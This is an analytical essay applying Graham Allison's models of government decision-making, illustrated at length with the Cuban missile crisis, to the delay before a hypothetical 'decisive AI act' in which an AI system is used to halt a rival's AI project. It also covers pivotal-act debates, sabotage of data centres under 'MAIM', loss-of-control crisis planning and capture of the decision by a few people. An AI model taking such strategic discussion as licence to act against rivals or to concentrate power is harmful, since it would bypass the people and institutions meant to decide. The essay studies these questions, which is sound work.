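# Organizational theories of decision delay applied to decisive uses of AI

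## What is a decisive AI act, and why would deciding on one take time?

A decisive AI act is a use of advanced artificial intelligence meant to stop rival AI development or set it back by a long time. The idea is still hypothetical. Researchers worried about AI have argued over it for years, and writers on national security have taken it up since 2025. Both groups mostly ask whether such an act would work and whether anyone should attempt it. They say much less about the decision delay, which is the time between the capability existing and someone ordering or refusing its use. During that time, a board, a cabinet or a small group of people would have to decide. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have studied how governments make decisions, mostly in wars and crises, and their theories offer some guide to where a decision of this kind would slow down.

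### Pivotal acts and the case against planning one

The older term for a decisive AI act is "pivotal act", which comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, defines it in *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He deliberately sets such a long horizon to keep the term "guarded", so that people cannot stretch it to cover whatever they are already working on. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability, with red aces good and black ones fatal. Raising the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 per cent would be pivotal,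 but dealing the cards one per cent more slowly would not.

Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act include a large boost to human intelligence, running copies of human minds at high speed, and a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. Only the last is also a decisive AI act. More importantly for a study of decisions, a pivotal act succeeds by definition, while a decisive AI act can fail or do great harm, and the people deciding on it cannot know the outcome beforehand.

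Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, criticized the plan itself in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets many AGI projects run, one will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first lab with a safe system should therefore use it to wreck everyone else's hardware. He argued that a lab that close to AGI will have other startling capabilities and can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

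Critch also described how the plan would affect the lab that held it. Recruits would have to tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and neighbouring institutions would stop cooperating. As the staff grew, colleagues would start to suspect one another of losing their resolve. If the lab did obtain the technology, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could shut the lab down or defend themselves. Departing staff would tell other companies about the plan, and those companies would race harder out of fear. Critch thought humanity should have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, but that AGI labs were the wrong organizations to build it.

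Critch offered no cases to support these predictions. Two of them bear directly on delay. Mutual suspicion inside a lab should slow a decision, while fear of losing the chance should speed it up. The argument doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

Critch's critics thought he had the danger backwards. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one replied, doubting that anyone could persuade the United Nations to care in time. When Critch then proposed spreading the work across many institutions and states, Yudkowsky asked who would run the worldwide monitoring and what violence they would use on countries that refused it. He said he had chosen his usual example, "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI systems), to be frank about how frightening these acts are. Another commenter argued that safety-minded projects would already be slower than careless ones, so any unnecessary step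 added to their work "seems like suicide". Critch's route is plainly the saner one if there is time to bring in outsiders, but every extra approval is a risk if there isn't, and neither side tried to estimate how long the approvals would take.

### The version for states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to governments instead of companies. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state seeks sole control of superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear that it will either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. So the rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort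 strike the data centres with missiles. Hackers and blackmailed insiders could do much of this without advanced AI. The sabotage becomes a decisive AI act when an AI system carries it out, but the government faces much the same choice either way.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that fear of a rival's breakthrough could tempt leaders to act "before their window closes". One precedent they cite is the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. That case counts against expecting quick action, because the US government seriously considered the idea but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

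Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument about sabotage into three claims and gives each a probability. He gives 70 per cent to China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone, 60 per cent to China then attacking American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and 60 per cent to the United States backing down. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. Delaney finds the strategic case for attacking strong, but he lowers the second probability partly because starting such an attack "may be psychologically and institutionally difficult". He adds that an AI project crosses no obvious line at which it becomes intolerable, so a government might have trouble saying when its deliberations ought to begin or end.

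### One player at the board

This literature says so little about institutional difficulty because of an assumption about who is deciding. The political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic description of that assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). According to Allison, most writing on foreign affairs treats a nation as a single person with one set of goals, one set of options and one estimate of what would follow from each, who picks the option whose consequences rank highest. An analyst can then reason backwards from a nation's action to the goal that the action best served. The analyst can also predict that a nation will be less likely to choose an option if its consequences get worse, and most of the theory of nuclear deterrence comes from that principle. For example, a country that can hit back after a surprise attack makes the consequences worse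 for the attacker, so an attack is less likely.

Allison called this the rational policy model, or Model I, though it is now better known as the rational-actor model. He thought it useful for many purposes but objected to what it hides, which he illustrated with chess. Someone who sees only the moves, on a screen, will assume that one player is making them. The moves might instead come from a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine (Model II, organizational process), or from several players with different aims who bargain over every move (Model III, bureaucratic politics).

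Recent work on AI races often keeps to Model I in its purest form. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff and works out when a nuclear power would strike first. Let V be the value of a successful strike, π the chance that it succeeds, D the damage if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays in either case. The attacker is indifferent when

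πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

which gives a threshold of V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Above the threshold it strikes, and below it waits. The worse the retaliation, the higher the bar. In the AGI race, by contrast, the threshold does not contain D at all. A player who holds back does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, since the others carry on, and so the prospect of disaster restrains nobody.

The algebra is sound for a single decision-maker. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that V is 60, D is 100 and I is 10, and that two officials disagree about the odds. The one who puts the chance of success at 90 per cent gets a threshold of about 22 and wants to strike. The other, who puts it at 50 per cent, gets a threshold of 120 and wants to wait. Both have applied the rule correctly. Because the formula has room for only one π, it can't predict what their government will do or how many days it will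 take to decide.

Delaney is unusually open about the simplification. He writes that he treats the United States and China as unified actors throughout, calls this "a somewhat accurate model of China", and concedes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in America. He argues that the US government would probably take more control once attacks began. That may be right, but someone would have to decide to take that control while the attacks were under way.

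### Thirteen days in 1962

Allison chose the missile crisis because it looked like the best possible case for Model I, with a small group carefully weighing its options under extreme threat. Most of the theories in the following sections also draw on the crisis, so the sequence of events matters. The dates up to 20 October come from *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998).

In August 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, told colleagues that the Soviet Union seemed to be building offensive missile sites in Cuba. The secretaries of state and defence, Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, disagreed, and on 19 September intelligence analysts judged in a formal estimate that such a deployment was incompatible with Soviet policy. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the sites, on the first such flight after the air force took over the missions from the CIA. Analysts recognized the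 missiles the next day, and President Kennedy was told on the morning of 16 October. He called in about fourteen advisers, later known as the ExComm, who discussed air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. By 17 October McNamara was the main advocate of a blockade, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson was its main opponent. The next evening most of the group favoured the blockade, but as they kept talking they lost that agreement. On 19 October separate teams wrote up the rival plans, and on 20 October Kennedy told the group to prepare the blockade but put off his final decision until he had spoken to the air force again. He announced it on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" (U.S. State Department, *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*), and over the next days some Soviet ships turned back. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to settle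 in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day one U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another without orders from Moscow. That evening Kennedy and a smaller group agreed to promise secretly to remove the Jupiters, without telling the rest of the ExComm. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October. The quarantine ended on 20 November, and the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

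Allison's Model I explains well why the government chose the blockade. Allison compares six options, from doing nothing to invasion, and the blockade comes out best as a middle course that showed resolve and left the next move to Khrushchev. Model I is much weaker at explaining the four days before the choice, when a majority formed and dissolved in a single evening, because people with one shared ranking of the options do not behave that way.

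Taking thirteen days may have led to a safer decision. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who said that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a century of change happening in ten years. At that rate, the thirteen days would shrink to about 31 hours.

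### Eight weeks: an invented case

The rest of the discussion applies the theories to one hypothetical example. An AI company has an unreleased system that its engineers judge could halt a rival's AI project in another country for about a year. They also judge that the opportunity will last about eight weeks, until changes on the rival's side close it. The example doesn't specify how the system would do this, since the theories concern the people deciding, not the method.

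Seven players matter to the decision. The company's chief executive controls the system from day to day, and the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The safety chief has to say whether the system will do what its operators ask and nothing more. A cloud provider owns the data centres the system would run on. The three players in government are the president; the defence secretary, who would have to deal with any retaliation; and the intelligence chief, whose agencies estimate how far the rival has got.

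A one-year halt to one project would probably not satisfy Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, but a year is a long time in the AI industry. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Eight weeks of deliberation would use up nearly half of a four-month lead and about a quarter of a seven-month one. These figures come from models that outsiders can test, so a lead in secret systems could be longer or shorter, and the company might not know which.

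A Model I rational actor would compare the options and then act, or refuse, as soon as it could learn nothing more by waiting. Seven players could take the full eight weeks for several reasons other than learning more.

One is a *stall*, in which no option gains the agreement it needs and inaction continues by default. The president waits for an intelligence estimate, the intelligence chief's analysts wait for access to the system, and the safety chief will not grant access before another month of tests, so day 56 passes without a decision. To the rival, this looks just like a refusal, although nobody refused and nobody can give reasons for refusing.

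In a *split*, the deciders divide into camps and end up with a compromise, or with contradictory actions, that no camp wanted. For example, the chief executive and the defence secretary might want to go ahead while the board and the intelligence chief want to do nothing. They settle on a limited version that each camp likes less than the other's plan, because it halts the rival for only three weeks and shows the rival exactly what the company can do.

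The third is *capture*, in which a few people take the decision and leave out others who have a formal or customary say. The president and the chief executive might settle the matter by phone in one evening, and the board would read about it afterwards. This is a small instance of the larger worry that AI will concentrate power in very few hands. Capture can involve almost no delay, which is part of its appeal to the people who do it. It can also follow a stall. In the seventh week, with the opportunity about to close and the estimate still not in, two people may stop waiting for the other five and decide on their own.

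## How do organizational routines delay a decision?

None of the seven players in the eight-week example works alone. The president relies on agencies to report what is happening, draft options and carry out orders, and the chief executive relies on engineers, testers and lawyers for much the same things. Allison's Model II, the organizational-process model, starts with these people and explains a government's actions by what its organizations were already doing. On this view, a decision can be late even when everyone is competent and nobody objects, because the leaders asked for something no organization has a procedure for.

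### From a problem to an action

Allison writes that every organization in a government has "a substantial life of its own". Leaders cannot handle foreign policy as a single job, so they divide it among organizations and give each the authority to run its share. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department handles military security and the CIA handles intelligence. Training, promotions and daily contacts all lead people in each organization to see their own share as the important one.

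An organization handles its share of a problem by following standard operating procedures, rules simple enough for hundreds of people to learn and apply without consulting one another. On average this works better than treating every case afresh, but organizations tend to handle unusual cases slowly or unsuitably. Bigger actions, such as a bombing raid, combine many procedures, so the organization rehearses them as a set. Allison calls each set a programme and the whole stock of them a repertoire. Leaders can choose only among the programmes their organization has rehearsed. By Allison's account, the Russian tsar could order only full mobilization or none in 1914, because his army had no programme for partial mobilization.

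Organizations also have conflicting goals, which they attend to one at a time. Most of these goals are to avoid something, such as a smaller budget or the loss of a mission to a rival service. The unit closest to a problem deals with it according to the goal that unit cares about most. When the next problem comes up, a different unit applies a different goal, and nobody weighs the two goals against each other.

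People in an organization search for new options only when something goes wrong that the routines don't cover. They look first for options close to the symptom, then for options close to the existing policy. An organization that has never had a certain kind of problem will therefore not have thought about it.

Allison therefore concludes that the best prediction of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. He presents this as a tendency, and allows that organizations do learn, though slowly, and sometimes change sharply after a disaster.

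### What Washington already knew on 19 September

On 19 September 1962, intelligence chiefs judged that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, but their organizations already held evidence that it was doing so. Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches riding high in the water and inferred that the cargo was bulky for its weight. A refugee had reported that Fidel Castro's private pilot, while drunk, boasted that Cuba had atomic weapons. On 12 September, a CIA agent had seen the back end of a strategic missile on a Cuban road.

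Allison follows each item through the system. The shipping report was filed with its inference, but the experts knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so they didn't find its use of lumber carriers odd. Refugee reports took about two weeks to process. The CIA had good reason to doubt them, since its file of missile reports for 1959, before any Soviet arms had reached Cuba, was five inches thick. The agent's sighting had to pass from a sub-agent to a master agent and then to Washington, which usually took nine to twelve days. It arrived on 21 September, two days after the meeting.

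Allison thinks the estimate was reasonable given the information that had reached the people who wrote it. He also thinks each procedure was defensible, so a reformer would have had trouble finding a step to cut. A faster route for agents' reports would have put the agents in danger, and extra staff for refugee interviews would mostly have produced more false reports sooner.

### The ten days before the flight

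The best-known delay in Allison's account came next. On 4 October, the committee that approved U-2 flights decided to photograph western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later, on 14 October. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, and the air force and the CIA fought over who would fly. The Defense Department wanted a pilot in uniform in case the Cubans shot the plane down. The CIA replied that intelligence flights were its job and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The air force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. Allison thought such a quarrel was almost inevitable because the two organizations had long competed for control of all U-2 intelligence.

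Records released since then shift much of the blame to the White House. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) traces the delay to 10 September, when the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, cancelled the one overflight left for that month and called a meeting for the same evening. Rusk feared an international uproar if the United States lost another U-2. He persuaded the group to replace the long flight with four short ones, two of them outside Cuban airspace and none over the west of the island. Kennedy approved the new schedule the next morning. McCone, the CIA's director, was on his honeymoon in France and did not learn how much shorter the flights were until he returned on 24 September.

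A CIA rule caused further delay by requiring any mission to be aborted if the forecast was for more than 25 per cent cloud. It was hurricane season, so the four flights were not completed until 7 October. Recognizable missile equipment had reached western Cuba by 17 or 18 September, so the United States found it almost a month later than it might have.

Holland also gives a different account of the ten days. Officials at the 4 October meeting asked for a study of alternatives to the U-2, due on 9 October, instead of ordering the flight. They recommended a single quick pass over western Cuba only on 9 October, and Kennedy promptly approved it. Bad weather and training the air force pilot took up the remaining five days, though Holland doesn't say how much each contributed. Political caution thus caused about half of the delay, and the handover between organizations caused only part of the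 rest.

Some smaller details have changed too. Allison says Major Rudolph Anderson took the photographs, but the pilot was Major Richard Heyser. Allison also credits Colonel Wright with noticing that the air-defence sites were laid out like those guarding missiles in the Soviet Union. In Holland's account, CIA officers had already marked out the suspicious area from an agent's report, and they asked Wright, who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, to put in the request because they feared that officials would dismiss one from the CIA.

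These corrections weaken Model II's most famous example. The month-long gap began when leaders overrode a routine of two flights a month across the whole island. But the cloud rule still made the cautious order much slower to carry out than anyone at the meeting had intended. The same episode shows how quick a practised routine can be. Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the interpretation centre the next morning, and the analysts found the missiles before four that afternoon.

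### The strike plan and the blockade

Once the ExComm began comparing options, many of its members wanted a quick, limited air strike on the missiles alone. The air force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, was to work out the details. According to Allison, it planned to bomb the missile sites, the storage depots, the airports and, as a courtesy to the navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The plan involved as many as 500 sorties, which bewildered the civilians. On 21 October Kennedy asked again about a smaller strike, and General Walter Sweeney told him he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness.

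Allison says that the planners had never studied the smaller strike in detail. They had ruled it out because they listed the missiles as "mobile", and mobile targets required extensive bombing. In the second week civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the limited strike became a viable option by the end of that week. The air force had given Kennedy an answer about a different operation from the one he asked about, and correcting this took about a week. Allison also calls Sweeney's answer false, which seems too strong. As he points out in his own Model I account, the Americans might not have identified every missile, and no small strike was guaranteed to destroy those they had missed.

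The navy had its procedure ready as well. A destroyer would signal an approaching ship to stop, then fire across its bow, and finally fire into its rudder. Kennedy cared more about giving Khrushchev time to think, so he ordered the navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. Participants later recalled that the navy objected but obeyed. Allison doubted this, because the first boarding took place at a spot consistent with the original line, up to 500 miles from Cuba. He admitted that his alternative was "somewhat speculative", and one boarding is weak evidence of where the whole line was stationed. His claim that McNamara distrusted the navy's routine is better supported. McNamara went in person to question the navy's chief, Admiral George Anderson, who waved the manual of navy regulations at him.

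Allison's account of the blockade contains another discredited scene, in which Soviet ships heading for the line stopped dead on the morning of 24 October and Rusk remarked that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball". The National Security Archive's *One Minute To Midnight (week 5)* (2008) calls this encounter a myth. The journalist Michael Dobbs re-plotted the ships' positions from naval intelligence logs and, as History News Network reports, found that they had turned round the day before, far from any American warship. The National Security Archive traces the mistake through several histories, including the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of Allison's paper. The correction nonetheless supports Model II, since Kennedy's advisers spent that morning worrying about a confrontation that was already over, presumably because the news was still making its way up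 to them.

Soviet behavior also gives Model II some support. The troops who built the missile sites knew about the U-2 but made no attempt to hide the sites from the air, which Heitchue (2022) attributes to their following standard practice.

### The case against Model II

The most thorough criticism leaves the history alone and goes after the logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object to the idea that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. They give the example of a rule in which each decision depends only on the previous one:

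x(t+1) = 3.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)).

If the first value is 0.4, the next five are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the sequence never settles down, even though every step follows the rule exactly. Bendor and Hammond use the example to show that someone could know an organization's rule perfectly and still be wrong to expect it to act tomorrow as it did today. They don't suggest that any real agency works like this. They also use Allison's own chess comparison against him. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few permitted moves, but those moves allow more games than anyone could ever play.

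A more damaging charge is that Allison misread the theory he was borrowing. Much of Model II comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of organizations, and Simon admired routines. He thought that habit frees people's attention for whatever is new, and that organizations let their members act more rationally than they could alone. Bendor and Hammond add that an organization can give the parts of a problem to different specialists, who work on them at the same time. It can also give several teams the same task, as the US Navy did when it developed the Polaris missile. If each of n independent teams has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

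1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Three teams with even odds will succeed between them 87.5 per cent of the time.

The disagreement is largely about what to compare an organization with. Any organization is slow compared with Allison's perfectly rational leader, who needs no help. Simon compared organizations with one ordinary person, who could never have run a blockade of Cuba. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States would have done in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot.

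That same year, David Welch argued in the journal *International Security* that leaders can override routines. Hoyt (2000) counts both articles among the high-profile critiques of this kind of theory. The records that Holland used support Welch, because they show that Bundy and Rusk redrew the flight plans for Cuba in one evening. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that Allison's revised edition still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

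Bendor and Hammond point out that Model II is supposed to be about routines but repeatedly includes organizations with conflicting aims, which are the subject of Model III. The dispute over the U-2 pilot was about organizational territory as well as procedure, so it is only partly evidence for Model II.

A narrower claim survives the criticism, namely that routines make familiar work fast, but unfamiliar work is slow because people have to devise the procedure as they go. Leaders can override a routine, but they can stop an activity much more easily than start a new one. For example, Rusk could cut back a flight plan in an evening, but Kennedy could not get a trained pilot that quickly.

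### A capability that nobody has to report

In the running example, the eight weeks begin when the company's engineers conclude that their system could halt the rival's project. The people with the authority to act may not know this yet, and Model II predicts the first delay at this point.

The safety chief probably does have a routine to follow. Leading AI developers have committed to taking certain safety and security measures if a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes these as "if-then commitments". They might get the system locked down within days. But the measures apply only to the developer, the thresholds vary from company to company, and outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Governments have also started to require reports of serious AI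 incidents, and the European Union's rule has applied since August 2026, but a system that is still unreleased and has hurt nobody has not caused an incident.

Washington's routines mostly track foreign AI projects rather than American ones. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers published by the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, explains that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The intelligence chief's analysts therefore have a routine for reporting the rival's progress. But the government depended at that time on voluntary information-sharing to learn what an American company could do in response, and Egan and colleagues expected this to become less adequate as companies had more to lose by being open.

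The chief executive could telephone the White House. Like the CIA staff who interviewed Cuban refugees, the official who took the call would have a report that might be true but came from a kind of source that often exaggerates. The normal response is to ask for an evaluation, and the evaluators would first have to work out what to test. Two or three weeks could easily go by without anyone having chosen to wait.

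### An option that nobody has rehearsed

Suppose the news does reach the president, who asks for a plan that halts the rival's project for a year and does no other damage. Model II predicts that each organization will respond with something it already knows how to do. The defence secretary's staff would adapt an existing military or cyber plan, which would probably include extra targets and preparations for retaliation. The company would follow its procedure for releasing a product. Its safety tests might show how customers could misuse the system, but the president needs to know whether the system will stop one project and leave everything else alone. The cloud provider would see the request as an unusually large order for computing power.

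The delays of 1962 give a rough sense of scale. A report from an unfamiliar source took about ten days to reach the top, the option the leaders had in mind took about another week to be properly studied, and weather and pilot training took five days. Together these come to about 22 days, or two fifths of the eight weeks, before any argument about whether to go ahead. Some of the steps could overlap, and messages travel faster now, but learning to do something for the first time is harder to speed up.

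An order doesn't guarantee action either. In late November 1941, after a warning of war, General Douglas MacArthur ordered his heavy bombers in the Philippines to move to a safer airfield. The move was still unfinished when Japan attacked, even though the defenders had nine hours' warning. Allison writes that the army had carried on with what it knew how to do, which was reinforcing the island.

### Which routines exist

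Some routines let a US president act quickly, and Egan and colleagues list the main ones. A declaration of national emergency can activate more than 130 separate legal powers. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them impose sanctions and restrict foreign transactions, and which featured in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue emergency directives that take effect within hours or days. In 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a piece of networking software after its maker disclosed a serious flaw. A standing Cyber Response Group, set up in 2016, brings senior officials from the security agencies together regularly, so they already know each other when a crisis begins.

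Nearly all of these are ways of blocking, restricting or disconnecting something. CISA's directives don't cover military and intelligence systems, and they cannot compel a private company to act unless it runs systems for the government. If the president has a week left and no workable plan for using the AI system, Model II predicts that the president will choose from the existing options. The government might sanction the rival's suppliers, for example, because it knows how to do that quickly. Everyone could then feel that they had acted, while the opportunity to use the AI system passed.

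Far fewer routines exist for AI itself. Egan and colleagues found that the Action Plan improved the flow of information between agencies but provided no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold. They recommended that a permanent group of officials write playbooks in advance that set out the government's legal powers and who needs to know about an emerging risk. Ordinary rulemaking offers little help because it typically takes two to three years. Plans also become outdated. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years.

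Mengesha and colleagues listed 28 imagined AI crises and 65 capabilities a government might need in response, such as containing a model or the computers it runs on. They set out to rate, for each pairing, whether a competent government could do what was needed in time without having prepared. The results are preliminary because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Existing agencies could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber crises than to crises in which people lose control of an AI system or someone uses AI to seize power.

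In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were needed at the same time, whereas in the Polaris case one successful team was enough. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of being ready (a made-up figure) and the chances were independent, the probabilities would multiply, and all 12 would be ready only 28 per cent of the time.

The pilot's most useful finding for recognition, which does not depend on the ratings, is that no named body in the United Kingdom is responsible for working out what capabilities government departments would need in an AI crisis. Yet Mengesha and colleagues regard the country's AI policy as by far the most advanced. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, which would cost little. In the running example, such an institution would at least give the chief executive someone to call whose job was to take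 the claim seriously.

Preparation would help less with designing the option. Both studies are about defending a country against harm from AI, and neither proposes a procedure for using an AI system to stop a rival. A government could write and rehearse one, which would probably save weeks. But the air force's plans for Cuba suggest a drawback. The officers had prepared for a large attack, so they offered Kennedy one, and for more than a week he had no properly studied alternative of the kind he wanted.

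## How does bargaining among officials split a decision?

In Model III, the bureaucratic-politics model, Allison explains a government's actions as the result of bargaining among the people at the top, whom he treats as players in a competitive game. He assumes that officials share power, disagree about what to do, and face a choice that matters enough to fight over. Kennedy's advisers, for example, would have disagreed even if the air force had given them exactly the plan they asked for. An official who thinks the wrong decision could start a nuclear war has a duty to resist it, so the bargaining can be fierce even when everyone is acting in good faith.

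### Players, stakes and stands

In Washington, the main players are the president, the heads of the big departments and their personal staffs. Junior officials write most of the proposals, and members of Congress and journalists apply pressure from outside. Each job brings powers and duties, and the duties can conflict. For example, the secretary of state advises the president but also leads a department that expects its chief to defend it. A secretary who gives way to the defence secretary to stay close to the president will lose some of the department's loyalty.

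A player's *stakes* are whatever the decision could help or harm. They include the national interest as the player sees it, the player's organization, programmes the player has backed, and personal ambitions. *Power* comes from formal authority, expertise and outside support, from skill in using them, and from a reputation for winning. A defeat damages that reputation, so players pick issues they expect to win.

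A player's *stand* is the option they argue for. Allison's best-known claim is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that people's jobs shape the policies they support. His example is a dispute over the B-36, a long-range bomber. Admiral Radford testified that it was a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the air force said it could destroy distant targets that armies would need years to reach. Allison thought jobs predicted stands very reliably on budgets and weapons purchases. He was more cautious about other issues, because people also bring "baggage" to a job, such as old commitments and debts.

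What officials want also depends on their rank. Department heads want to commit their colleagues to a plan, and junior officials want to win their boss's confidence. The president usually wants to keep options open until some of the uncertainty clears up, and so may have good reason to wait while everyone else is pressing for an answer.

### How a government gets a result nobody wanted

Bargaining follows regular routes, which Allison first called "circuits" and later "action channels". A channel determines who takes part, when they join, and whose staff will carry out the decision. For example, weapons purchases go through the yearly budget, while responses to a crisis go through the White House, the main security departments and anyone else the president invites. Deadlines force officials to take up issues they were too busy to consider earlier. Each official concentrates on the part that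 must be settled that day, and those who are unsure tend to lose to those who sound certain.

Sometimes one side wins. More often, Allison argues, officials push for different things and produce an outcome none of them intended. It may be a compromise, or a set of smaller decisions that different people made at different meetings. Leaders also keep decisions vague to build support. In Allison's words, "different people must agree with slightly different things for quite different reasons". But the people who carry out the decision need clear instructions, and vague ones give opponents a chance to delay.

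Bargaining can also delay a decision before anyone knows there is one to make. In 1962 the Republicans made Cuba the main issue of their congressional campaign. Kennedy responded by denying that the Soviet Union had put offensive weapons there, and on 13 September he promised to act if it did. McCone had privately told Kennedy of his suspicions in August and been received coldly. He sent four more warnings by telegram during his honeymoon, but his deputy at the CIA, General Marshall Carter, knew how Kennedy had reacted and was reluctant to circulate them outside the agency. Kennedy's public promise also limited what he could do once the missiles were found.

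### From air strike to blockade

The table shows where the main players stood when the ExComm began discussions, according to Allison. The last column applies a crude version of his rule, in which military officials favour force and diplomats favour talks.

| Player | Office | First position | Did office predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Kennedy | President | Limited air strike | No clear prediction |
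| Robert McNamara | Secretary of defence | No military response | No |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads of the armed services | Attack Cuba and remove Castro | Yes |
| Dean Rusk | Secretary of state | Air strike | No |
| Adlai Stevenson | Ambassador to the United Nations | Diplomacy | Yes |
| John McCone | Director of the CIA | Air strike | No clear prediction |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Diplomacy | No clear prediction |
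| Robert Kennedy | Attorney general | Anything but an air strike | No clear prediction |
| Theodore Sorensen | President's special counsel | A strong response, short of disaster | No clear prediction |
| Dean Acheson | None | Air strike | No clear prediction |

An official's post clearly predicts which side they took in only four of the ten cases, and two of those four predictions are wrong. Some officials also changed sides. By the formal meeting on 20 October, Rusk was presenting the case for the blockade alongside McNamara, and Bundy was presenting the case for the air strike.

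In Allison's account, nobody began the week wanting a blockade. McNamara first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, since it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. That argument did not help Kennedy, who had publicly promised to act. McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, then took up the blockade as a fallback. They were in a strong position because the Defense Department would carry out any military option and Kennedy trusted McNamara's judgment.

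On 17 October Kennedy flew to Connecticut for a campaign event, so that the Soviet government would not guess what he knew. While he was away, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen joined McNamara's side. They met the president at the airport that evening with a four-page memorandum. Its best argument was the air force's claim that it could not confine a strike to the missiles. Allison thinks it also mattered to Kennedy that the three men he trusted most now opposed the strike.

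The next evening, Kennedy told the group that he leaned towards a blockade and wanted it ready by Monday. The Joint Chiefs delayed his departure on Friday to argue for the strike. He then told Robert Kennedy and Sorensen to pull the group together quickly, because "delay and dissension" would otherwise plague whatever he decided. The supporters of the strike reopened the argument that morning anyway, until Robert Kennedy told them that the president could not possibly order one. Acheson stayed away the next day, and the rest of the group accepted Sorensen's draft of a speech announcing the blockade.

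The group accepted Kennedy's choice about a day and a half after he made it. Preparations for Monday were already under way, so this part of the argument probably delayed the blockade very little. Allison called the reconstruction tentative. He relied heavily on accounts by Kennedy's aides, who had reasons to present themselves as having urged caution, and the transcripts of Kennedy's recordings of the meetings did not appear as a book until 1997.

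### Did Kennedy have to bargain?

Model III attracted more criticism than either of Allison's other models, enough by 1980 to fill a review article, *Allison and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Smith, 1980). Krasner (1972) made the central objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, arguing that the model hides the president's power. Presidents appoint department heads, can dismiss them, and choose whom to listen to. Robert Kennedy, as attorney general, had no official claim to a part in the missile crisis and took part because his brother wanted him there. After a U-2 was shot down on 27 October, the president overruled the ExComm's decision to bomb an air-defence site.

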